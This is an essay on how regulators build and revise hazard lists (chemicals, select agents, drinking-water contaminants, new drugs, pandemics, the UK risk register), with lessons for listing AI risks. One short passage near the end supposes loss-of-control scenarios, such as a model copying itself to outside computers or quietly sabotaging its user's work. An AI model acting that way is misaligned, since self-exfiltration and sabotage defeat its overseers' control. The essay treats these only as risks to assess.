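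An open category has no effect until somebody with time and expertise builds a case for using it. Doctors had known since the 1960s that workers who breathed n-hexane could lose feeling and strength in their hands and feet, but the open-category clause had been available for more than 17 years before anybody successfully used it for nerve damage.

Even so, the clause is better designed than the open category in the EU's AI Code. A public body makes the case for adding a hazard, which must be about as worrying as those already on the list. Under the Code, providers assess their own models against only an abstract definition. The AI Office could adopt a similar test without changing the law by asking whether a proposed risk is at least as serious as the four specified ones.

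Another drawback of the light duties is that a chemical can stay in use for years after it joins the Candidate List. CHEM Trust's *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026), from a group that campaigns against harmful chemicals, points out that manufacturers can still legally use 23 of the listed substances in plastic that touches food. The EU's food safety agency reviewed them and concluded that only the authorisation for melamine needed another look. The agency may well be right, since a hazardous chemical can reach food in amounts too small to matter. But shoppers who hear that a substance is "of very high concern" will probably assume that it isn't allowed in plastic that touches their food.

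### US select agents

A 2002 US law requires the government to list pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. A laboratory that holds one must register, let the FBI vet its staff, and accept inspections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists threats to people, and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) lists threats to animals and plants. The two agencies share responsibility for those that threaten both people and animals.

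APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) lists the factors that the agriculture department must consider when deciding whether to list an agent, including the agent's effect on health and on the sale of farm products, how it causes disease and spreads, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The department can also consider anything else it thinks appropriate. In 2018 Congress required it to consider whether listing an agent would seriously hinder research into solutions for the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off.

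No AI list has a similar factor, though one would be useful. People who study how models could assist with an attack or evade control are often trying to prevent these outcomes. If a listing made their work much harder, it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

The agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse belong to a group with stricter rules, called Tier 1. Laboratories must check whether staff are suitable before giving them access to these agents, and keep monitoring them afterwards. In December 2024, CDC moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 because it can spread between people, kills many of those it infects and can cause severe long-term effects. APHIS had forgotten to propose the same change to its own list, so it made the change in its final rule. A top tier lets a regulator reserve the most expensive precautions for the worst hazards. When two agencies share a list,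 they also have to keep their versions consistent.

On the same day, CDC and APHIS completed a review of the whole list by issuing CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) and the APHIS rule. They removed five agents, effective 16 January 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). Three were species of Brucella, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The others were a crop pathogen and a virus that kills horses.

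APHIS had received 44 comments in favour of delisting all three Brucella species, 11 in favour of delisting one of them, and two against. Many came from researchers and the livestock industry, who were burdened by the rules. APHIS also weighed the merits. It explained that, under the law, listing depends on how likely someone is to use an agent as a weapon and what would follow, so a deadly disease does not automatically belong on the list. It considered Brucella an unlikely weapon, noted that antibiotics and a vaccine exist, and agreed that the rules had held back research on better vaccines. It also replied to each objection.

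Other rules made the removals safer. Farmers and vets must still report brucellosis in livestock, and laboratory safety recommendations for Brucella did not change. A regulator can safely delist a hazard sooner when another law still covers it. Few such laws exist for frontier models, so an AI regulator would need to keep some monitoring in place after delisting a risk.

The law requires a review every two years, but this one took almost five. APHIS first asked for comments in March 2020 and made its formal proposal in January 2024. That proposal combined the removals, which most people supported, with many changes to laboratory rules, which drew legal and practical objections. APHIS eventually issued the list changes separately, and could presumably have done so sooner if it had never combined them with the disputed rules.

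### A list of candidates for drinking-water limits

Since 1996 the Safe Drinking Water Act has required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish a list of unregulated contaminants, called the Contaminant Candidate List, every five years. A contaminant belongs on the list if it may need regulation and it occurs, or EPA expects it to occur, in public water systems. EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List (CCL) and Regulatory Determination* dates the lists to 1998, 2005, 2009, 2016 and 2022, which is somewhat less often than the law requires.

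EPA published a draft of the sixth list in April 2026 and expected to sign the final version by 17 November. *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 6* (2026) explains how the agency chose the entries. Staff began with 25,305 chemicals drawn from databases of health effects and of contaminants found in water. They scored each chemical on both counts, used the scores to cut the number to 274, and excluded some that the agency had recently dealt with or planned to list as part of a group. Reviewers then examined the remaining 213 one by one and proposed 75. The draft also contains four groups of chemicals and nine microbes.

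EPA's screening is far more systematic than any published method for an AI list. EPA also asked the public for nominations and received eleven, but most of the list comes from the screening. Its main weakness is that a chemical nobody has studied will score low, however dangerous it is.

Every five years EPA must decide whether to regulate at least five candidates. It can decide to regulate only if a contaminant passes all three tests:

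- It may harm people's health.
- It occurs in public water systems, or there is a substantial likelihood that it will, often enough and at high enough levels to concern public health officials.
- Regulation offers a "meaningful opportunity" to reduce the risk, in the "sole judgment" of the agency's head.

EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) reports the latest round. Of the 81 entries on the 2022 list, 35 passed the first check for usable data, and only 14 had enough data for EPA to apply the three tests. The agency made decisions on nine of the 14 and chose not to regulate any of them. Two commenters wanted it to regulate all nine because each could harm health, but EPA replied that this satisfied only one of the tests. At most 0.2 percent of the water systems tested had any measurement above the level of concern, so the nine decisions look reasonable.

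The contaminants that EPA never made a decision about are more troubling. *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), by PEER, a group that supports government environmental workers, counts 209 different chemicals and chemical groups on the six lists but only 41 final decisions of any kind, so EPA has never decided about roughly four in five. Only two of the chemicals, PFOA and a related one called PFOS, have led to a final regulation, though that alone proves little because most candidates on a screening list should turn out not to need regulation.

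A quota of five decisions may make this worse, because every decision counts towards it whether or not the contaminant matters. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised EPA's choices. According to EWG, an environmental group, a GAO director told senators that EPA had based 20 decisions not to regulate on which contaminants had data, rather than on which caused most concern. EPA could have collected more data, but the law limits its main monitoring programme to 30 unregulated contaminants every five years.

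#### Perchlorate and PFAS

Perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel that can interfere with the thyroid, was on the first list in 1998. EPA made a preliminary decision in 2008 not to regulate it, then reversed that decision in February 2011. The reversal was the first time EPA had recommended regulating a new contaminant since the 1996 law, according to GAO's *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2011).

After deciding to regulate a contaminant, EPA has two years to propose a limit and another 18 months to finalise it, with a possible nine-month extension. The agency proposed a limit for perchlorate in 2019, six years late, then withdrew its decision to regulate in 2020. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that EPA had no power to withdraw that decision. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026) restarted the process. According to EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*,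 a legal settlement requires the agency to sign a final rule by 21 May 2027. The deadline falls 29 years after perchlorate was first listed.

*EPA Proposes Drinking Water Standard for Perchlorate* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026) reports that EPA now believes the benefits of the new perchlorate limit would not justify its costs, but the agency has to regulate anyway. Because a decision to regulate is nearly impossible to reverse and a contaminant can remain a candidate indefinitely, an agency has a good reason to put off deciding.

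Regulation of PFOA and PFOS moved only slightly faster. They belong to PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals that manufacturers use in non-stick coatings and waterproof materials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026), EPA listed them in 2009, had water systems test for them from 2013 to 2015, decided to regulate them in 2021, and set limits in 2024. Water systems have until April 2029 to comply. In May 2026 EPA proposed extending the deadline to 2031, but it had not finalised the change by 21 November, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026).

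The 2026 draft list shows how a regulator can list a hazard instead of acting on it. EPA called its addition of microplastics a "historic action", according to PEER's *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026). In June the agency left microplastics out of its next monitoring programme, even though several states had asked it to include them (Willson, *EPA punts on microplastics in tap water monitoring rule*, 2026). The proposal would not require utilities to test for microplastics or pharmaceuticals for the next five years (SEJ, *After Bold Pledge, EPA Shelves Microplastics Testing In Drinking Water*, 2026).

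EPA's technical excuse for microplastics is that nobody has a validated way to measure them in drinking water, or a definition based on which kinds harm health. Listing them to encourage that research is sensible, but someone has to pay for it and set a deadline. A capability could likewise stay on OpenAI's list of research categories for years if nobody has a duty to develop the missing test.

### Substitutes and group entries

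When officials list a chemical, manufacturers can switch to a similar, unlisted one that may be just as harmful. This is called regrettable substitution. The usual example is bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use in hard plastics and heat-sensitive receipt paper. BPA can mimic the hormone oestrogen. ECHA added it to the Candidate List in January 2017, and the EU banned it from receipt paper from January 2020.

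Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, which has a very similar structure. ECHA surveyed the industry and found that the amount of receipt paper made with bisphenol S roughly doubled in 2019, to about 187,000 tonnes. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden had already reviewed 32 studies in *Bisphenol S and F* (2015) and found that both substitutes affected hormones about as strongly as BPA. ECHA did not list bisphenol S until 2023.

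Shoppers' worries about BPA started this switch, and the timing suggests that the approaching ban caused most of it, so it's hard to say how much the Candidate List contributed. The example is better evidence of what companies do when they have to give up a chemical than of what listing alone does.

PFAS are another example. Manufacturers replaced PFOA with GenX chemicals, which turned out to have health risks of their own. EPA's 2024 rule limited PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion and GenX to 10. To save time, the agency had proposed the GenX limit at the same time as it decided to regulate GenX. Opponents argued that this broke the procedure in the law, and in May 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw the limit on procedural grounds. If EPA proceeds, GenX will have no federal limit, though PFOA still will. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* lists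 the other limits that would also be withdrawn.

The obvious remedy is to list related chemicals as a group. EPA's draft list covers all unregulated PFAS that contain at least one of three chemical structures. Companies have made more than 4,000 PFAS, and most have so little data that EPA considered it impractical to evaluate them separately. The definition also covers future replacements that contain one of these structures. *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, has backed a far-reaching restriction on PFAS as a group.

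Group entries can include harmless members. In 2019 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that a large family of flame retardants varied too much for a single assessment, but that regulators could divide it into 14 subclasses. The European Commission's 2026 plan for future restrictions replaced an entry for "PVC and its additives" with several more specific groups, according to *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026). EPA avoids some of this problem by stating that it may list a whole group but regulate only part of it.

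AI regulators have mostly started with groups of hazards. "CBRN" covers many kinds of weapon, so a provider can't satisfy the entry by addressing one pathogen and ignoring a similar one. The risk of substitution is greater in testing, because a model trained to refuse questions about the pathogens in a standard evaluation may still help with others. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some test questions secret and changing them regularly. The entry for harmful manipulation covers so many activities that a single test could hardly represent them all. The flame retardant committee's approach would suit it better, with separate assessments for, say, political persuasion and fraud.

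### Who assesses and who decides

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which still influences how agencies make decisions about hazards. Critics had accused regulators of adjusting the science to fit decisions they had already made. The committee distinguished risk assessment (estimating how much harm a hazard causes) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). It recommended that before each decision, agencies publish a written assessment that clearly separates the scientific basis for their conclusions from the policy basis.

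The committee rejected a proposal to give the two jobs to separate organisations, with a central body carrying out assessments, partly because assessors need to know what decision their work is for.

EPA's 2008 decision on perchlorate shows what can go wrong when an agency mixes assessing evidence with making policy. GAO called the process "atypical" and said it "lacked transparency", according to WaterWorld's *GAO Report Targets EPA Inaction on Drinking Water Contaminants*. The law does at least mark one step as a policy decision. After the tests on health and exposure, it leaves the third test to the "sole judgment" of EPA's head. Outsiders can therefore accept the agency's evidence on the first two and still object to its decision.

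REACH more fully separates assessing a hazard from deciding how to regulate it. When the Member State Committee considers a chemical for the Candidate List, it asks only whether the chemical meets the criteria in Article 57, and leaves costs for later. When the EU considers restricting a chemical, one ECHA committee assesses the risk and another assesses the economic and social effects. The Commission then proposes a decision for member states to vote on. This separation makes it harder for a company to get a chemical off the list by arguing that it is useful.

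The main objection to strict separation is that assessors can't avoid value judgements. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discusses studies of dioxin in which different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a borderline case as a tumour risks exaggerating the danger, while ignoring it risks missing a real one. Which mistake is worse depends on the consequences, so the classification isn't purely a scientific question. REACH's "equivalent level of concern" involves an even plainer value judgement, since no experiment can show that nerve damage is as worrying as cancer. The committee that makes this judgement consists of government appointees.

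Strict separation can also produce assessments that nobody can use. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), another National Research Council committee recommended that officials and assessors plan each assessment together, starting with the options open to the officials. Otherwise, scientists may spend years refining an estimate that would not change the decision.

These objections rule out completely separating the assessment from the decision, but they don't weaken the case for publishing the two as separate documents. Officials can help choose the questions and leave the answers to the assessors, who can explain how they treated borderline evidence. The chairs of the EU's AI Code explained why they dropped discrimination from the mandatory list, but they didn't publish a separate assessment of the evidence.

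## How do listing bodies handle hazards that are new or have not yet caused harm?

EPA's screening relies on existing studies, so it works badly for new hazards. Other bodies routinely deal with them. Drug agencies list a new substance provisionally and gather the evidence afterwards. The World Health Organization has put an unknown disease on its list of research priorities, and it now ranks whole families of viruses. The British government describes a bad but plausible version of each possible disaster and scores it.

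### The EU's early warning system for new drugs

Ecstasy and similar synthetic drugs took European governments by surprise in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1997 the EU responded with a system in which countries share information about a new drug, experts assess its risks, and the EU decides whether to control it. The EMCDDA, the predecessor of the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), described this history in its 2019 guidelines.

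Most new drugs are first found when police or customs officers seize a powder and a laboratory analyses it. EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* explains that the country's warning system sends the chemical data to the EU agency, which checks the scientific literature and issues a "formal notification" to the whole network. Laboratories often can't get a reference sample of a new drug, so they use the chemical data to identify it. Once they add the drug to their routine screening, they can find it in other seizures and in samples from poisoned patients.

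A notification to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) puts a drug on a watch list but does not ban it under EU law, so the agency can list the drug before anybody has shown that it is harmful. At the end of 2025 the agency was monitoring 1,050 substances (EUDA, 2026). It can watch some of them more closely or issue public health warnings.

If the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states thinks a drug might pose a risk across the EU, the agency writes an initial report, and a series of deadlines begins. The agency's founding regulation, on EUR-Lex, covers the first three steps in the table, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA* (2021) covers the rest. The dates in the table are for 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC, three stimulants in the synthetic cathinone group.

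| Step | Deadline | The three cathinones |
|---|---|---|
| Agency submits initial report | 5 weeks after asking other EU agencies for data, or 6 for a group of similar drugs | 4 April 2025 |
| Commission requests a risk assessment | 2 weeks | 15 April 2025 |
| Agency submits the risk assessment | 6 weeks, unless the Commission extends it | 27 May 2025 |
| Commission adopts controls | "Without undue delay" | 14 October 2025 |
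| Parliament and member states can object | 2 months, which they can extend by 2 more | Controls in force 12 January 2026 |
| Countries change their own laws | 6 months | Due 12 July 2026 |

The first two dates come from the Austrian Parliament, and the others from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) and EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026). The scientists delivered their work on the day it was due. The Commission then took 20 weeks to act on it, and the whole process, from the initial report to the deadline for national laws, lasted 15 months.

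None of these drugs was new by then, since laboratories had detected 4-BMC in the EU by 2011 and 2-MMC and NEP by 2013. The delay is easy to defend for 2-MMC, because 1,902 of the 2,196 cases reported up to 2024 occurred in the last three years. It is harder to defend for NEP, because six countries had reported 63 deaths of people who had taken it, although the Commission's directive doesn't specify when they died or whether NEP was the cause.

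The Commission controlled 4-BMC although no country had reported a death involving it, largely because it closely resembles cathinones already under international control. The Commission acknowledged that information on the three drugs' toxicity was limited and that nobody had properly studied whether they cause dependence. IARC uses similar reasoning when it classifies an agent because it belongs to a class of known carcinogens, though IARC classifications carry no criminal penalties.

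EUDA's *Infographic* shows 41 new drugs in 2010, 101 in 2014, between 46 and 55 a year from 2017 to 2021, and 50 in 2025. The agency attributes part of the fall to controls in Europe and in the countries where the drugs are made.

Very few of these drugs reach the later steps. EMCDDA's guidelines record 676 notifications between 2005 and 2018 but only 23 risk assessments. The EU later controlled 18 of the 23 drugs, and the United Nations controlled the other five. The agency may be very good at choosing which drugs to assess, or the assessment may have become a formality. It was less of a formality in the early years. EUDA's *Interactive timeline. 25 years of the EU Early Warning System (EWS)* shows that the EU assessed MBDB, ketamine and GHB but then only kept monitoring them.

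The important choice is therefore which drugs get an initial report, and the regulation doesn't require the agency to explain why it has not written one. The rule for the last step is better, because if the Commission decides not to control a drug after an assessment, it must give its reasons to the European Parliament and the member states within six weeks. Listing bodies usually have to justify only the hazards they add, so an omission can go unexplained for years.

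The system also helps people who will never read the list. Hospitals, for example, can learn from an alert what to look for while the legal process is still under way. EMCDDA's *An update from the EU Early Warning System* (2015) reports that the agency issued 16 public health alerts and carried out six risk assessments in 2014. In 2025 the agency launched a separate alert system for serious drug-related risks, which EUDA describes as complementing early warning.

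### Temporary bans in the United States

US law allows officials to ban a drug before they finish assessing it. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To add a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally needs a scientific evaluation from the health department and has to consider eight factors.

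If a drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public safety", DEA can put it in Schedule I temporarily after 30 days' notice. It has to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by one more year if it has started the procedure for permanent scheduling. The ban lapses if DEA hasn't completed that procedure by then.

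The time limit is the best part of this design because the agency has to produce evidence for keeping the drug listed before the temporary ban expires. With saccharin, the people who wanted it off the list had to produce the evidence.

Fentanyl, a very potent opioid, strained this system because chemists can alter its molecule in many ways that keep its effects. Each time DEA banned one version, traffickers could switch to another. In February 2018, DEA issued a temporary order covering all "fentanyl-related substances", a class defined by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. The order applied to any unlisted compound with one or more of these changes, including compounds that nobody had yet made.

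DEA could have kept the order in place for three years at most on its own authority. Congress kept it in force by extending it in February 2020 and several more times while debating whether to make it permanent, according to Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. The order was due to expire in September 2025, as AAOMS's *Bill to combat illicit fentanyl signed into law* notes. U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the listing permanent that July, after more than seven years of provisional listing.

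An expiry date works only if officials are willing to let the listing lapse. During an overdose crisis, few politicians would want to explain why they had let a ban on fentanyl-related substances expire. A temporary listing of a frightening hazard will probably become permanent in the same way unless the law specifies what evidence would justify renewal.

### Are class-wide bans too broad?

The first objection to the fentanyl ban is that the class includes compounds that aren't dangerous. *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law*, an article in the drug policy magazine Filter, points out that some of them are less potent than fentanyl. Others may do nothing, because a small change to a molecule can stop it from activating the body's opioid receptors, or even make it block them, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Prosecutors don't have to show that the compound in a case is harmful, and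 trafficking in large enough amounts carries a minimum sentence of ten years.

The second objection is that bans slow research. Scientists who want to study a Schedule I drug need a special registration, approval for their experiments and secure storage. This makes it harder to find out which members of the class are harmless or could even be useful. For example, a compound that blocks opioid receptors might be useful as a medicine. The 2025 law makes registration easier for some researchers, but it leaves out the Biden administration's 2021 proposal for a faster way to remove or reclassify members of the class that turn out to be less dangerous.

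Listing a whole class of compounds is much easier to justify when those that prove harmless can be removed quickly, because officials then don't have to be right about every compound.

Critics also doubted that making the listing permanent would achieve much. FEDagent's *HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law as DEA Updates on Drug Seizures* (2025) notes that the class had already been in Schedule I for seven years and quotes Ju Nyeong Park of Brown University, who called the country's drug policies "not evidence based".

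The European evidence suggests that class-wide bans reduce supply, but that manufacturers then move to a different class. EUDA reports that the supply to Europe fell after China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in July 2021. Some production then moved to Europe. In 2022 a new group appeared, semi-synthetic cannabinoids, which manufacturers make by modifying compounds from the cannabis plant. Laboratories had identified 40 of them by the end of 2025. The first, HHC, came under international control in December 2025, but by then sellers already had replacements.

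Opioids followed a similar path, with a family called nitazenes largely replacing fentanyl derivatives in Europe since 2019. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and EUDA expects another family, the orphines, to fill part of the gap. Five EU countries reported 18 deaths of people exposed to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026. Some of these drugs are hundreds of times more potent than heroin, so a successful ban can push users towards something worse. Banning a whole class makes substitution harder, because chemists need a new kind of molecule instead of a minor variation, but laboratories still have to watch for new drugs.

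### Disease X and virus families

The World Health Organization (WHO) faces a similar problem with epidemics, except that nobody designs the new threats to get around its list. Scientists had known about Ebola since 1976, but no licensed vaccine existed when an epidemic began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. WHO responded with a research plan, the R&D Blueprint, and in December 2015 its experts drew up a short list of diseases that needed urgent work.

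A disease qualified for WHO's list if it could cause a major epidemic and the available vaccines and treatments were inadequate. Experts considered factors such as how easily it spread between people, how many patients died and how it might evolve. WHO left out influenza and HIV, though both are very dangerous, because they already had large research programmes. It didn't rank diseases by danger alone because the list was a guide to where extra money would do most good.

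In February 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its disease list, to stand for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people. Any list of named diseases directs money towards the last few epidemics, and the new entry was meant to correct this. Researchers can't develop a vaccine for an unknown virus, but they can develop methods that work for many viruses. These include vaccine technologies that scientists can adapt once they have a new virus's genetic sequence, and clinical trial plans written in advance.

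A placeholder like Disease X is easy to list because it puts no duties on anyone. It is also vague, so WHO can't easily say when the world has done enough about it, whereas it can check whether a vaccine exists for a known disease like Lassa fever.

Covid-19 appeared two years later, and many people called it the first Disease X. The label fits, since the virus was previously unknown. But the 2018 list also named SARS and MERS, which are caused by closely related coronaviruses. Researchers working on MERS had learned how to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and vaccine developers used the same technique for Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first vaccine trial began on 16 March. Adaptable vaccine technology, which Disease X was meant to encourage, also mattered. The two contributions are hard to separate, but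 Covid-19 is at least as good an argument for studying families of viruses as it is for having a placeholder.

In 2024, more than 200 scientists reviewed 28 families of viruses and a group of bacteria for WHO, covering 1,652 pathogens. They rated the danger of each family and chose "prototype" pathogens for researchers to study, in the hope that the findings will apply to related ones. WHO wanted to stop research from concentrating on a few well-known viruses while their relatives went unstudied. It also kept a placeholder, now called "Pathogen X", for threats that might fall outside these families.

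This approach assumes that related viruses are alike in the ways that matter for vaccines and treatments. That was true of the coronavirus spike protein, but it won't always be. The new list also has more than 30 priority pathogens, many more than the old one, and funders can't treat them all as urgent. It is too early to say whether the change has improved research.

### How the UK scores disasters

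The UK has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers threats such as terrorism in more detail. The 2023 register contained 89 risks, including pandemics, floods and attacks on infrastructure.

A government department takes responsibility for each risk and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. For a flood, the scenario might specify how much land is under water and how many homes lose power. Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the assumptions.

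Officials score how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within a set period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. For attacks, they consider whether anybody intends to carry one out, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. There are five bands:

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
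| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each band covers probabilities about five times as high as those in the band below. These wide bands suit hazards with little data, because experts who can't agree whether a probability is 6 or 20 percent can still agree on a score of 4.

Officials also give impact an overall score from 1 to 5, which combines deaths and injuries, economic damage, disruption to essential services, environmental harm and several other effects. The 2023 register gave a pandemic 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, based on a scenario with up to 840,000 deaths.

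The method can assess an event that has never happened, as long as somebody can describe it. It also requires officials to assign a probability, which neither the AI Act nor California's law does. Its main weakness for the most severe events is that the highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people can get the same score as one that kills hundreds of thousands.

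### What the Covid Inquiry found

For years the register had warned of a pandemic, but mostly of influenza. The 2017 edition said that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people in the UK. It assessed other new infectious diseases separately, and estimated that an outbreak of one might give several thousand people symptoms and kill up to 100. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

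In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Its premise was that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so officials planned for large numbers of deaths and gave little thought to preventing them. They had no plan for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had hardly considered lockdowns before they imposed one.

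The Inquiry blamed the risk assessment for part of this. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, and paid too little attention to how one emergency can cause others and to who would be most vulnerable. The link between the assessment and the government's strategy was also weak. In 2016, for example, an exercise about a MERS outbreak raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but officials didn't follow it up properly.

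Planning for influenza was of some use, because officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic and used it as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. A single scenario is also more practical, since a hospital can't prepare separately for ten different pandemics. But planners could have varied the few features that change the response most, such as whether people can spread the disease before they feel ill and whether any existing drug works against it. Assuming a higher death toll from the same disease would not have exposed the gaps.

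The government had changed some of its methods before the Inquiry reported. In 2021 it asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review them, and for the next assessment it looked further ahead and consulted more outside experts. The 2023 register described a general respiratory pandemic instead of an influenza pandemic. Hallett still recommended using a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. She also called for regular pandemic exercises and "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for flaws in official plans.

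Since then, the government has started updating its assessments continuously instead of every two years or so, and it ran a large pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. The register it published in January 2025 still used reasonable worst-case scenarios, so the government has only partly followed Hallett's advice on that point.

Slow harms remain a problem for this method. The 2023 register described AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually makes other things worse, so it did not give AI its own scenario and score. That approach may suit the effects of AI on employment, but it suits an AI-assisted cyberattack much less well, because an attack is a sudden event that officials could describe and score.

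### Which technique suits which kind of ignorance

Sometimes regulators know the class of hazard but not its members. They can be confident that traffickers will sell new opioids next year, but not which ones. In such cases it works well to list the whole class, have laboratories look for new members, and quickly exempt harmless ones. Much of cyber offence is similar, because nobody can list the techniques that next year's models will be able to help with. An entry for the whole class will cover them, and evaluators can add tests as new techniques appear.

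If the class of hazard is unknown, there is nothing specific to test for, and it would be unfair to fine a company for failing to prevent a harm that nobody had imagined. A placeholder such as Disease X can still justify spending on things that would help with many hazards, such as incident reporting and a reserve of skilled testers. A duty to look for unlisted risks, like the one in the EU's Code, gives providers something more definite to do than a placeholder would.

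Scenario scoring is most useful when people can describe a hazard but disagree about its size. Loss of control is a good candidate, because experts' estimates of its probability differ enormously. Wide bands would let them record roughly where they disagree. A regulator should score several scenarios, perhaps including a model that copies itself to outside computers and one that quietly sabotages the work of the company using it, since each would need different safeguards.

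Planners can easily misjudge what they don't know about a hazard. British planners assumed the next pandemic would be influenza and worried about how many people it might kill. They also didn't know which virus would cause it, and a list organized by virus family, like WHO's, would have prompted them to plan for a coronavirus as well. What officials don't know about a hazard can also change quickly. Nitazenes were unfamiliar to most European drug officials before 2019, but once laboratories had identified a few, officials could expect more of them and ban the whole family.

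## Do hazard lists follow risk or attention?

Officials who prepare for unfamiliar hazards must choose which to study first, and current worries can easily influence that choice. To measure this influence, researchers need an estimate of risk that doesn't depend on how much people discuss a hazard. Death statistics are a good place to start because governments record the causes of most deaths.

### Misjudged causes of death

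In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared mortality statistics with people's guesses about how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. For one experiment, they recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper. They told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from each of the other causes.

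The table shows some results from the first group. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that is less sensitive to extreme answers. The last column shows the number of deaths that a local daily newspaper reported.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
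| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 111 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so their guesses covered a much narrower range than the real figures. They also consistently misjudged particular causes. For example, they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed 15 times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues call a cause overestimated if its estimate was high relative to those for other causes with a similar death toll. Homicide could therefore count as overestimated even though its estimate was less than half the true number, because the estimates for suicide and diabetes were much further off.

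The newspaper's coverage seemed to explain this pattern. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, and almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Textbooks have cited the study ever since as evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk.

That conclusion now looks too strong. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, notes that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested the pattern statistically, and runs the test on their data and on two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries the media over-reported dramatic deaths and under-reported quiet ones, such as strokes, but only the American participants overestimated the dramatic causes. Across the three studies, the data favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by five or seven to one, depending on the measure of drama.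 People's guesses followed the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than they followed news coverage.

The samples are small, and the new analysis compares only how people ranked the causes, so it could miss subtler distortions. It also does not show whether the media influence which problems people want governments to tackle. Still, news coverage is clearly a poor guide to how often something kills people, even if the public partly corrects for it by drawing on personal experience. That experience is much less help with a new hazard such as an engineered pathogen, because people don't know anyone it has harmed, whereas most know somebody who has had a stroke.

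### What EPA's own staff found

Public misjudgements would matter less if officials corrected for them. In a 1986 and 1987 study called *Unfinished Business*, EPA checked whether its priorities matched the risks. Morgenstern (1987), who ran the office that published the study, describes how it worked in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

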